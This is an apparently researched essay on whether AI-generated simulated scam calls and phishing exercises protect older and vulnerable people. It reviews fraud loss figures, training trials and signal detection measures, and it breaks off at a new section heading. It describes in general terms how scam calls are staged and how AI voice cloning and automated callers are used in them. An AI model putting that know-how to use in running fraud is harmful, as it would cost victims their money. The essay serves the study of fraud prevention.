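# Can AI-Generated Simulated Scams Give Vulnerable People Lasting Protection?

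## Simulated scams and the argument for using them

In a simulated scam, a bank, employer or research group sends people a harmless imitation of a fraud attempt to train or test them. The familiar form is the fake phishing email, which companies send to their own staff under a trusted sender's name to see who clicks. Software can now hold a spoken conversation and copy a particular person's voice, so the imitation can also be a phone call.

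Suppose a 78-year-old woman agreed some weeks ago to let her bank test her with simulated scams. One afternoon she gets a call from a tearful voice very like her grandson's, saying that he has crashed a car, that he needs bail money within the hour and that she mustn't tell his mother. She asks where to send the money. Another voice then tells her that her grandson is safe and that this was the exercise she signed up for, and goes through the points at which she could have stopped. She has lost no money. The bank wants to know whether she is now less likely to pay a criminal who tries the same thing next year, and she might want to know whether the fright was worth it.

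### What older people lose

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People aged 60 and over filed a fifth of the complaints and reported $7.748 billion in losses, which was 37% of the total and 59% more than they reported the year before. Their average loss was $38,500, compared with $20,699 across all ages, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000 each. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count that overlaps with the FBI's. According to AARP's *New FBI Report*, people aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion to fraud in 2025 in the FTC's count, and younger adults reported losing $2.3 billion.

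Both counts include only what victims report, and many are too embarrassed to report. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) cites an FTC estimate that older adults may have lost as much as $81.5 billion in 2024, but reported only $2.4 billion. If even a tenth of the difference was actually lost, a study that counts only reported losses will miss most of the money.

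Older people do not seem to fall for scams more often than others. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) summarises a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost money to scams in 2025 and found no difference in the rate by age. The size of the loss does vary with age. So "vulnerable people", meaning those at higher risk of being defrauded or of being badly harmed by fraud, are not simply the old.

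The FBI tracked AI as a separate factor in 2025 and found it in 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, of which people over 60 lost $352 million. The true figure is probably higher, because analysts applied the label only where the victim mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Even so, $352 million is less than a twentieth of what people over 60 reported losing. Calls from a fake relative in distress are a vivid example, but they accounted for just over $5 million in claimed losses. People over 60 lost far more to investment fraud ($3.5 billion), fake technical support ($1.04 billion), romance and other confidence scams ($584 million) and government impersonation ($413 million). An exercise built only around fake-relative calls would prepare people for a small part of the danger.

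### How a phone scam runs, and what AI changes

Voice phishing, fraud by phone call in which the caller poses as someone the target trusts, tends to follow the same steps: contact, a borrowed identity, urgency, secrecy and payment. Arshad describes the case of Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, who took a call from an unknown number one morning in May (contact). A man told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help (borrowed identity). He ordered her to get dressed and leave the house at once (urgency). He asked whether anyone was with her and told her not to speak (secrecy). Over five hours she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places (payment). When she could not find her daughter at the grocery store where the caller had promised to release her, Del Mastro phoned her and learned that she had been at work all day.

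The steps of these scams stay much the same when the caller's assumed identity changes. The Senate Aging Committee describes an 82-year-old in Florida, Sharon Brightwell, who heard her daughter's voice sobbing about a car accident and gave a courier at her door more than $15,000 in cash for bail. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), an experiment on software that warns people of scams during a call, researchers built a five-stage script from real voice phishing cases. In that script, the caller poses as a prosecutor and accuses the target of involvement in a crime, whereas the other two callers posed as a daughter.

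AI changes two of these steps. It makes it easier to borrow an identity. A voice-cloning system takes a recording of someone, often from a video on social media, and extracts traits such as tone and accent. A second model uses those traits to generate new speech, and a third turns the result into sound. The security firm McAfee needed three seconds of audio to make a clone with an 85% match to the original speaker. In 2025, the testing organisation Consumer Reports tried six commercial products, and four let its researchers clone a voice from public audio if they just ticked a box declaring that they had the right to do so.

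The other change is that an automated call can now hold a conversation. Criminals used to choose between recorded messages, which could ring thousands of people but not answer them, and human callers, who could answer but talked to one person at a time. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system in which a language model phones people and talks with them. The researchers built it from ordinary commercial services and tested it on volunteers.

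It is unclear how much this saves criminals. Researchers who ran a survey experiment in 2026 estimated that a human scam caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice systems they examined would make between $1 and $3 an hour, before the cost of building the system. But few scam callers earn US wages. The FBI describes investment scam operations in Southeast Asia that run on the forced labour of trafficked people, and AI would save those operations less. The falling price also helps people fighting scams, since a bank no longer needs to hire actors to run practice scam calls with a hundred thousand customers.

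### Whether people can hear the difference

Training would be simple if listeners could tell a synthetic voice from a human one, since trainers could teach them what to listen for. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether 22 people in the United States could do this. Each heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, the openings of scam calls about a bank account, taxes, a lottery or a prize. Human speakers recorded half the clips, and a commercial speech system produced the other half from the same scripts, some calm and some urgent. Listeners answered "AI", "human" or "unsure" for each clip.

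They were right 37.5% of the time. That looks worse than guessing, but the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, and someone who guessed blindly and said "unsure" to a quarter of the clips would also score 37.5%. The better measure is d′, which separates the ability to tell two things apart (discrimination) from a general readiness to give one answer (response bias):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of AI clips that a listener labels "AI", F is the share of human clips wrongly labelled "AI", and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If H and F are equal, d′ is zero and the listener's labels don't distinguish AI clips from human ones. The average d′ was about zero.

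The listeners misjudged clips because they took "um", pauses and stumbles as signs of a human being, though the researchers had scripted these for both the human and the synthetic voices. They also distrusted voices that sounded smooth or flat, and so mistook several human recordings for AI. About half of the listeners were "very confident" about some of the clips that most of them got wrong. The nine of the 22 who had taken part in security awareness programmes still misjudged an average of 9.6 clips out of 16, hardly better than the group as a whole. With only 22 listeners and two synthetic voices, the experiment is too small for the exact percentage to be reliable.

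The 2026 survey experiment was much larger. It assigned 4,100 US adults to recordings or transcripts of one of five scams, voiced by AI systems or by humans, and asked whether they would go along with the request. Those who heard AI voices identified them correctly 70.3% of the time, but those who heard human voices recognised them as human in only 24.3% to 45.8% of cases, so participants tended to answer "AI" whichever they heard. If every unrecognised human is counted as an "AI" verdict, the formula above gives a d′ between about 0.4 and −0.2 for those averages. Bhatti and colleagues found a slight lean towards "human" and the survey a strong lean towards "AI", but neither found much ability to tell the two apart. Regular users of AI did no better than people who had never used it.

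In the survey, 16.5% of participants said they would comply with the AI caller or were unsure. The rate was lowest for requests from a card company or an email provider and highest, at 36.1%, for a cloned voice of a sister in distress. The best AI voices were as persuasive as human callers, and sometimes slightly more so. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, whether or not they thought the voice was human.

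The participants answered a questionnaire knowing that nothing was at stake, and a frightened parent may behave quite differently. Neither experiment used the voice of someone the listener knew. A mother might notice what a stranger would miss, but Del Mastro and Brightwell did not. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, has found that people lower their defences when a voice resembles one they know.

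It makes little sense to train people to listen for flaws in synthetic speech, because even someone who always recognised it would miss every human scammer and reject the honest automated calls that clinics and banks make. ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026) recommends checking the claimed emergency instead of judging the voice. That means hanging up, then ringing the person or institution on a number you already had. CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, adds that people should never trust a number the caller supplies, and should keep an excuse ready for ending the call, such as "My daughter-in-law told me to hang up". The FBI suggests that families agree on a code word.

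Calling back lets people tell a real call from a fake one without having to judge the call itself. If the call was genuine, the grandson picks up his phone, or the bank loses a few minutes. In both the Brightwell and Del Mastro cases, speaking to the daughter exposed the fraud at once, but too late. Scammers know this, which is why the caller kept Del Mastro on the line for five hours. The hard part is hanging up while someone who sounds like your child is begging you not to. A leaflet cannot give people practice at hanging up and calling back under that kind of pressure, and this is the best reason for wanting a simulation.

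### The parts of a simulated scam

A simulated scam has a lure, a recorded response, and a debrief that explains what was fake and which signs gave it away. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) describe a simple one in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, which they ran on 3,000 staff at Arizona State University in 2017. The lure was an automated call to a work phone, with a message about a problem such as a tax lawsuit or withheld pay. Anyone who pressed 1 was asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which fraudsters can use to steal an identity. For the response, the system recorded that a person had pressed a digit, but not which one. The debrief followed immediately, in the researcher's own voice so that it would not sound like part of the scam.

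Of the 3,000, 148 keyed in at least one digit. After subtracting 37 people who said in the survey that they had not believed the call, the researchers estimated that it had possibly tricked 111, or 3.7%. Most calls had reached only an answering machine, so the rate among people who listened was higher. The identity the caller claimed mattered most. Messages that seemed to come from the university possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, and messages that seemed to come from the tax authority possibly tricked 3 of 600. The researchers were measuring susceptibility and called each person once, so the study cannot show whether the debrief protected anyone afterwards.

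Their calls were unannounced simulations, which the recipient takes for real until the debrief. In an announced simulation, the person knows throughout that it is an exercise, as with the training services in South Korea and Japan that let people practise on an artificial scammer. Unannounced simulations can be run with or without consent. The university staff had not consented, and their complaints halted the study for about 12 hours. The 78-year-old woman had agreed to be tested but did not know when the call would come.

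An announced simulation deceives nobody and is less likely to frighten people, but it shows how they behave when they know the caller is a fraud, which a real victim does not. An unannounced simulation shows how people normally behave, but it deceives them and can frighten them. Asking for consent beforehand makes the deception less serious. It may also leave people on their guard for a few weeks, which distorts the measurement, though they might consider the extra caution a benefit.

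### The argument in six premises

The argument that simulated scams protect people needs six premises, and shortfalls in the first four compound. Suppose half of the people at risk take part, half of those learn from the practice, half of those would use what they learned in a real call, and half of those still remember it when the call comes. The programme then protects one in sixteen of the people at risk. These numbers are invented, but they show how training that works well in the laboratory can do little outside it.

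1. **Practice teaches recognition.** People who have been through a simulation spot the pattern of a scam more often, without taking genuine callers for criminals. Since the voice gives nothing away, they have to recognise the hurry, the secrecy and the odd form of payment. The idea has a close relative in inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened manipulation together with its rebuttal.
2. **Recognition carries over to real losses.** Those who do well in the exercise also lose less money to criminals, including in frauds that look nothing like the exercise. An investment scam can take weeks or months to reach the request for money.
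3. **The effect lasts.** Nobody knows when the real call will come, and it may be years after the practice.
4. **It reaches the vulnerable.** The people with most to lose have to take part and be able to learn from it. Those who volunteer for a bank's exercise may be the ones who would have hung up anyway.
5. **It does not cost more in distrust and distress than it saves.** Someone who has learned to suspect every caller may hang up on the hospital, and someone who failed the test may feel foolish enough to stop answering the phone.
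6. **Organisations can do it without wronging the trainee.** A bank that lies to a customer for her own good is still lying to her, and a good result does not settle whether it may.

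## What would count as protection

The bank that called the 78-year-old woman wants to know whether she will pay a criminal next year. It could ask her in a year, but most researchers who study scam training measure its effects the same day. Across studies, the measures range from how confident people feel to how much money they lose, and a course can improve one without changing the next.

### From confidence to money lost

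| Outcome | What researchers record | Why success may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure people are that they can spot a scam | People misjudge their own skill |
| Stated intention | What people say they would do if a caller asked for money | Saying "I'd hang up" is easy when nobody is crying on the line |
| Quiz score | What people know about fraud | Someone can know that banks never ask for a PIN and still read it out to a convincing caller |
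| Recognition of warning signs | Whether people can sort scams from genuine messages | Test-takers know that they should be looking for scams, and victims don't |
| Compliance with a simulated scam | Whether people click, press a key or give a number | The real fraud may look nothing like the exercise |
| Money lost to real fraud | What criminals took | This is the harm itself |

Training can raise people's confidence without making them better at spotting scams. In *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), 214 young and older adults judged 24 emails, half of them scams. Some then received training, and everyone judged 24 more. People in the interactive version of the training read a list of common signs of an email scam, typed them out, and then clicked on them in three examples. Their confidence in their answers rose from 7.25 to 7.68 out of 10, but they were right about 64%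 of the time both before and after.

Training also changes knowledge and attitudes more easily than behaviour. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies of cybersecurity training and found that it improved things like knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. It improved behaviour by 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. Prümmer and colleagues conclude that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour, but that seems too strong, since the interval includes both no effect and a large one. The estimate is uncertain partly because fewer studies measured behaviour. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, which summarises the same analysis, 48 of the studies measured intentions, knowledge or attitudes and 33 measured behaviour, in some cases by relying on what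 participants said about themselves.

A good score on a recognition test may not predict safety outside the test either. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave a phishing test to people in a long-running field study that logs what happens on participants' computers. People who scored higher also reported better security intentions, but their scores were unrelated to whether malicious software, files or web addresses turned up in the logs. Malware reaches computers by many routes besides email, so this result doesn't prove the test useless, but a high score isn't enough reason to assume that someone is safer.

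Unannounced simulations come closer to measuring the harm, because people who believe researchers are watching them tend to act as they think they should, according to *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review. But researchers still have to decide what counts as falling for the simulated scam. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers posing as an invented government agency contacted older people about a possible breach of their retirement benefits account. While 68.5% did not engage at all, 15.1% engaged but seemed wary and gave no information, and 16.4% engaged without scepticism. Nearly three-quarters of this last group gave personal information. So the failure rate was 31.5% if engaging counts as failing, and about 12% if only giving information does. A course that made people less likely to engage,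 but no less likely to give information, would lower only the first rate.

Even the stricter count doesn't measure whether people lose money, because researchers can test whether someone reads out a number but can't ask her to empty her savings account.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone who hangs up on every caller will never lose money to voice phishing, but she will also miss calls from her doctor. To find out whether a course has improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious, researchers need to know how people treat genuine contacts as well as scams.

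Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a tumour on a scan, keeps the two apart. Suppose that every call strikes the listener as suspicious to some degree. Scams on average seem more suspicious than genuine calls, but the two overlap, because some scammers are smooth and some real bank staff are pushy. The listener sets a threshold and rejects every call that seems more suspicious than that. Two numbers then describe her. The first is the same d′ that showed how poorly listeners told AI voices from human ones. It is still z(H) − z(F), but H is now the share of scams she rejects (hits) and F the share of genuine calls she rejects (false alarms). The function z gives 0 for a share of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%, and d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scam and the average genuine call as she perceives them. The second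 number, c, measures response bias:

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

It is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The value is zero if she leans neither way, positive if she is reluctant to call anything a scam, and negative if she is quick to do so.

Suppose that before training she rejects 70% of scams and 10% of genuine calls. Then z(H) is 0.524 and z(F) is −1.282, which makes d′ about 1.81. Now imagine two courses. One teaches her to notice hurry, secrecy and odd forms of payment (the signs course). The other tells her over and over that anyone might be a criminal (the suspicion course). Either way she ends up rejecting 85% of scams. If she gets 18 genuine calls a month, this is how the courses compare:

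| | Scams rejected | Genuine calls rejected | d′ | c | Genuine calls lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | about 2 |
| After the signs course | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 | about 2 |
| After the suspicion course | 85% | 22% | 1.81 | −0.13 | about 4 |

A company that sends its staff only fake emails and counts the clicks can measure H but not F. On such a test both courses score 85%, and the company might well choose the suspicion course because it is cheaper. A lower c is not in itself a bad sign, since c falls after both courses. After the signs course she is as tolerant of genuine callers as before, but scams now seem less like genuine calls, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured.

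The training that Alberts and colleagues tested worked like the suspicion course. Before it, the interactive group correctly judged 70% of the scam emails and 59% of the genuine ones. Afterwards they got 81% of the scams right but only 46% of the genuine emails, which is worse than guessing. The group averages give a d′ of about 0.75 before and 0.78 after, and the researchers' analysis found no change in d′ for either age group. But c fell from −0.16 to −0.52. People who only read the list of signs shifted in the same direction and judged 80% of the scams correctly, so the interactive part added little.

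This is probably because genuine messages carry warning signs too. The signs on the list included urgency and a request to click on a link, and many honest companies send emails with both. In the experiment behind *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a collection of test emails, each extra sign made participants more likely to judge a phishing email correctly but cut the odds of judging a genuine one correctly by about 32%. People who apply the signs mechanically will reject more genuine messages as well as more scams.

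Alberts and colleagues think the extra caution may still protect people, and they could be right. It depends on what people do when they reject a call. If the woman hangs up and rings the bank on a number she already had, two more rejected calls a month take up a few minutes of her time. If she never speaks to the hospital, they may do her considerable harm. Most tests miss this difference because they offer only "scam" and "genuine" as answers. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, used a better test with 40 phishing and genuine emails. Participants said how malicious each email seemed and what they would do with it, and one option was to look for further information.

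Signal detection also has a weakness when applied to fraud. *Many phish in the 𝒞* points out that existing models of phishing assume a person always decides in one fixed way. They also combine every kind of persuasion into a single number, d′. A mother decides very differently when she is sorting emails at her desk than when she hears what sounds like her daughter screaming on the phone, so her d′ for emails may be a poor guide to how well she would detect a scam call.

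### Rare scams are easier to miss

Half of the emails that Alberts and colleagues used were scams. Hakim et al. (2020) cite an estimate that only 1 in 392 emails in real inboxes is phishing. At that rate, someone who rejected 85% of phishing emails and 22% of genuine ones would throw away about 100 genuine emails for every phishing email they caught.

The rarity of scams may also change how well people detect them. Most of the evidence comes from people who search images for rare targets. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, people find a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms, so the main change is in c: they become reluctant to say that a target is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox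 and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets are even rarer outside the laboratory, at well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

For email, the evidence is mixed on whether attacks are more likely to succeed when they are rare. The security firm Kaspersky describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock had 33 students handle 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1%. If that is right, better spam filters make people more likely to fall for the few attacks that get through, because they have stopped expecting them. But each student in the 1% condition saw only three attacks, so a few mistakes could have decided the result. In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to reproduce the finding with a larger set of real emails. Wei found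 no significant difference in d′, in c or in the share of phishing emails missed, whether phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the total.

Some of this reluctance would be reasonable. Someone who wants to keep her expected losses down should reject a contact when

(how typical its features are of scams ÷ how typical they are of genuine contacts) > (genuine contacts per scam) × (cost of rejecting a genuine one ÷ cost of accepting a scam)

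Suppose, to take an invented figure, that accepting a scam is 100 times as bad as rejecting a genuine contact. If one call in ten is a scam, there are nine genuine calls per scam and the right-hand side is 0.09, so she should reject a call unless its features are at least 11 times as typical of genuine callers as of scammers. If one email in 392 is a scam, the right-hand side is 3.9, and she should reject only emails whose features are at least about four times as typical of scams as of genuine emails. If accepting a scam would lose her $38,500 and rejecting a genuine contact would only mean a five-minute call back, the ratio would be far higher than 100 and suspicion would nearly always be the better choice.

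Simulated scams make scams less rare, at least for a while. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to stop people missing rare targets when searching images. The only one that worked mixed in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on whether people had got them right. It also increased false alarms. A run of simulated scams, each with a debrief, closely resembles one of those bursts. If the parallel holds, part of what the bank's customers gain would be readiness to say "scam", not better judgement. But searching an X-ray for a knife is very different from talking to a fake prosecutor, so the parallel is only a reason to include genuine calls in the test.

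### Why few studies count real losses

Counting the people who lose money to criminals would avoid most of these problems, but it takes a lot of participants. In a trial of a phone-based training game in Uganda, 7.1% of untrained people and 5.7% of trained people said they had lost money to fraud in the previous six months, according to GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention* (GASA is the Global Anti-Scam Alliance). The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

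n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With shares of 0.071 and 0.057, n comes to about 4,800 per group, or 9,600 people in all. If researchers split 214 people, the number Alberts and colleagues had, into two groups, they could expect about eight victims in one and six in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

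If only half of the people in the training group do the training, the fall shrinks to 0.7 points and the study needs about 20,000 people per group. Particular kinds of fraud are rarer still. *Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* used survey data on 1,220 people, of whom 5.0% reported an investment fraud over five years and 4.4% a prize or lottery fraud. Researchers would have to follow about 6,700 people per group for five years to detect a course that cut investment fraud by a fifth.

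These measures count every victim equally, whatever the loss. But a small share of victims lose most of the money, and the FTC attributes the recent rise in older people's reported losses largely to cases above $100,000. A course that prevented hundreds of small losses but none of the ruinous ones would still greatly reduce the number of victims. Comparing total dollars lost has the opposite problem, since two or three very large losses in one group could outweigh all the others.

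Victims may also not say what happened to them. Beals (2014), in *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization*, asked 3,000 American adults the same questions about fraud under different headings. When the survey was presented as being about crime and began with questions about robbery and assault, 24% said that someone had defrauded them in the past year. Under a neutral heading, 28% did. Among people aged 65 and over, the estimates were 12% under the crime heading and 22% under the neutral one. Beals could not tell which heading gave the more accurate figure, and cites earlier research in which up to 70% of known victims of some frauds did not identify themselves as victims.

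This is a serious problem for trials of training, because a heading can change answers by four points, more than the 1.4 points in Uganda. Both groups get the same questionnaire, but only one has just spent an hour learning what fraud is. People in that group may now recognise an old loss as fraud and report it, which would make the training look worse than it is. Or they may be embarrassed to admit that they fell for something after the lesson, which would make it look better. Even if silence affects both groups equally, the study needs a larger sample. If half of all victims say nothing, it needs about 9,900 people per group instead of 4,800.

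Researchers can check survey answers against hard evidence, but rarely do. For *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?* (2024), DeLiema, Gao and colleagues surveyed people who had certainly sent money to scammers, because US postal inspectors had intercepted the envelopes. Of those approached, 23% responded, giving a sample of 934 people with an average age of 74. They had sent money between 1 and 168 times. *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (2024), by the same team, compares their answers with the inspectors' records. Lonely people and people who answered calls from unknown numbers reported more frauds, but the records did not show more for them. The records did show more for women and people with less social contact, who had not reported more. Researchers who rely on self-reports may therefore be wrong about who is at risk as well as how many people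 are.

Official complaints are no better as a measure of protection. The FTC estimates that older Americans lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*. The range is so wide because the FTC has to guess how much fraud goes unreported. Training can also increase complaints while reducing losses. In *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, Bird and Mazer (2026) found that trained people in the Uganda trial filed 67% more fraud complaints with the regulator, although fewer of them had lost money. Judged by the number of complaints, the game would have looked like a failure.

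A bank that runs simulated scams has the advantage of seeing its customers' payments without having to ask about them. But victims of phone scams often send the money themselves. Del Mastro's wires to Mexico and Brightwell's cash would have looked like ordinary business until the women realised what had happened and told someone.

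## Inoculation by exposure to a weakened scam

The idea that a harmless scam could protect people from a real one goes back to William McGuire, an American psychologist who studied resistance to persuasion in the early 1960s. He was interested in what he called cultural truisms, which are beliefs that almost nobody attacks, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He compared someone who holds such a belief to a person raised in a germ-free room, who is healthy but has no defences. When he and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis attacked these beliefs with strong arguments, many people abandoned them.

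McGuire's remedy imitates vaccination. It starts with a warning that someone is going to attack the belief. The warning creates what he called threat, the recognition that one's own position is vulnerable. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, a review of the theory, describes threat as what motivates people to build a defence. People then face a weakened attack, strong enough to make them think but too weak to change their minds, and a rebuttal explains what is wrong with it. Finally, they practise resisting, for instance by writing their own rebuttals. With the 78-year-old woman, the bank would warn her that careful people fall for calls from fake grandsons and play her a short imitation with no money at stake. It would then explain what the hurry and the secrecy were for, and have her practise hanging up and ringing her real grandson.

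Researchers disagree about how much threat people need. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, a study of vaccine misinformation, links greater threat to greater resistance, though it notes that a meta-analysis could not confirm the link. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests that people need only enough threat to realise they are vulnerable, and that more may not help. If so, a bank gains little by frightening its customers beyond the point where they think "that could have been me".

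McGuire also tried giving people reasons in favour of their beliefs, with no attack to rebut, and this protected them much less. He thought that people who have never doubted a belief find the reasons for it too obvious to need stating. Much fraud advice has the same weakness. The woman already agrees that she should not read out her PIN, so she has little reason to study a leaflet about it.

### Learning a message or learning a technique

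Inoculation can be passive, where people read or watch a rebuttal that someone else has prepared, or active, where they work out the rebuttal themselves or make the decisions, as players do in a game.

Trainers can teach people that a particular email about a suspended Social Security number is fake, but criminals can rewrite the email. They can instead teach a technique, such as inventing a deadline, and hope that people will recognise it in scams they have never seen. McGuire's experiments give some support to that hope. In the 1961 paper quoted in the University of Florida's *Inoculation and prebunking*, he and Papageorgis predicted that exposure to weakened arguments would also protect people against arguments the training had not covered, and they found that it did.

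*ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) applied inoculation to scams with a phone game that takes about 15 minutes. Players make choices in simulated scams, then learn which of six techniques the scammer used: fake popularity, false authority, small requests that grow, urgency, strong emotion, and appeals to what a decent person ought to do. The researchers randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to this game, to about 10 minutes of awareness videos and safety tips, or to a simple game about a running dinosaur. Participants judged five scams and five genuine offers before and afterwards.

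The ShieldUp! players improved more at spotting scams than either of the other groups, and the effect was moderate. They also became warier of genuine cashback offers and discounts. After 21 days they were still better at spotting scams, while the extra wariness had faded. But the researchers did not retest the dinosaur group, so they could not tell how much of the later result came from taking similar tests three times.

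### Where the medical analogy breaks

Simulated scams broadly resemble vaccination in that people meet a mild version of a scam before they meet a real one, and what they learn may also apply to similar scams. The analogy fits the way scams work less well.

McGuire's participants had a belief to defend, but a scam caller who tells a woman that her grandson has crashed a car isn't arguing with anything she believes. He is giving her new, false information and a reason to act on it. If she holds any untested belief, it may be her confidence that she would never fall for a scam, which the training has to weaken rather than protect.

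Scammers, unlike viruses, also adapt their approach to the target. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* draws on interviews with people in China who had lost money, and describes how scammers combine a channel, a borrowed identity and a tailored story so that the first contact seems ordinary. One victim got a message from a classmate's account. Others heard from supposed customer service staff or police officers. A caller can change the story when a target hesitates, and so can a conversational AI system.

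Scammers also rely on pressure more than on argument. *Mixed-methods Analysis of Consumer Fraud Reports* (2021) examines 600 reports of callers posing as officials of the Social Security Administration, the US agency that pays retirement and disability benefits. The callers threatened people with arrest and frozen bank accounts, then offered to drop the charges for gift cards, wire transfers or cash paid into a cryptocurrency machine. A rebuttal does not help much here, because the target isn't weighing reasons. Roy and colleagues note that fear and excitement make people decide impulsively, and that more information seldom changes what they do in that state.

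It is hard to say what a weakened scam is. A vaccine maker removes what makes a virus dangerous and keeps what the immune system needs to recognise it. In a phone scam, fear may be both the dangerous part and the part people need to practise recognising. If a bank leaves fear out of a simulated call, the customer practises while calm and may lose the skill when frightened. If the bank keeps it in, the exercise may harm her. Scam emails are easier to weaken, because people can learn to check a sender's address without being afraid.

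### Robb and Wendel's experiment

Robb and Wendel, in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, tested inoculation against scammers who pose as the SSA, mainly by email. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,065 US residents through an online panel, and 712 of them finished both parts of the study and passed its attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four programmes:

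- Interactive training with five emails and a letter, three of them genuine SSA messages and three fakes. People guessed whether each was real, then learned the answer and saw tips placed on the message itself, for instance beside the sender's address. Half of them finished within 4.6 minutes.
- Written tips with the same advice but no messages to practise on.
- A warning about scams that the SSA already sends to the public.
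- A text about internet addiction, as a comparison.

The test took place one to 13 days later. It consisted of eight emails, two letters and two text messages, seven of them fake and five genuine. Some claimed to come from Amazon, the Red Cross or a service for disability claims, none of which had appeared in the training.

| Programme | Correct answers (of 12) | Fakes taken for genuine (of 7) | Genuine messages taken for fakes (of 5) |
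|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addiction text | 8.11 | 2.24 | 1.65 |
| Written tips | 8.10 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Existing SSA warning | 7.92 | 2.41 | 1.68 |
| Interactive training | 8.93 | 1.81 | 1.26 |

Interactive training added 0.82 correct answers, or about 0.47 standard deviations. Neither the tips nor the SSA's warning had a detectable effect. The trained group rejected 74% of the fakes and 25% of the genuine messages, compared with 68% and 33% in the comparison group. These averages give a d′ of about 1.32 for the trained group and 0.91 for the comparison group, with c close to zero for both. So the training made people better at telling the messages apart without making them more suspicious, whereas the participants in Alberts and colleagues' experiment only became more suspicious.

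The most likely reason is that the interactive training included genuine messages. The training produced a statistically significant gain on four of the 12 test messages, and three of those four were genuine ones from the SSA. For example, 85% of people who had the training correctly accepted an email about replacing a lost Social Security card, compared with 64% of those who didn't. People seem to have learned what the agency's real messages look like at least as much as how scammers imitate them. McGuire's method has no step for teaching people to recognize genuine messages, so the result may owe more to ordinary practice with feedback than to inoculation. The distinction matters little to a bank that only wants its customers to be safer, and such a bank would do well to include some genuine calls in the exercise.

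The evidence that written tips fail is weaker than it seems. In an early version of a second test, the list of emails showed every sender's full address, so people could see addresses ending in ".gov" next to the imitations. Among the 438 people who took that version, written tips worked about as well as interactive training. Robb and Wendel later ran another experiment with Marti DeLiema of the University of Minnesota. According to AARP's *Research Tests ‘Inoculation’ Against Social Security Scams*, written tips helped there too, though less than practice did, and practice helped more with emails than with fake websites. Reading tips may be enough when the giveaway is in plain view, though practice may matter more if people have to look for it.

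In the first experiment the test emails looked just like the training emails, so people might have learned only how to use that screen. Robb and Wendel therefore drew a new national sample and tested it in a working email program. About two weeks after training, 533 people completed the test. Those who had done the interactive version judged an average of 5.41 of the eight emails correctly, against 4.68 in the comparison group. This gain of 0.73 was almost the same as the 0.74 for emails in the first experiment. Trained people also opened more email headers, which show the technical details of where a message came from (2.36 on average, against 1.12). They accepted fewer fakes, but unlike in the first experiment, the drop in genuine messages rejected was not statistically significant. In both experiments the effect weakened with time, and after four weeks it was no longer statistically significant.

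### From email to the phone

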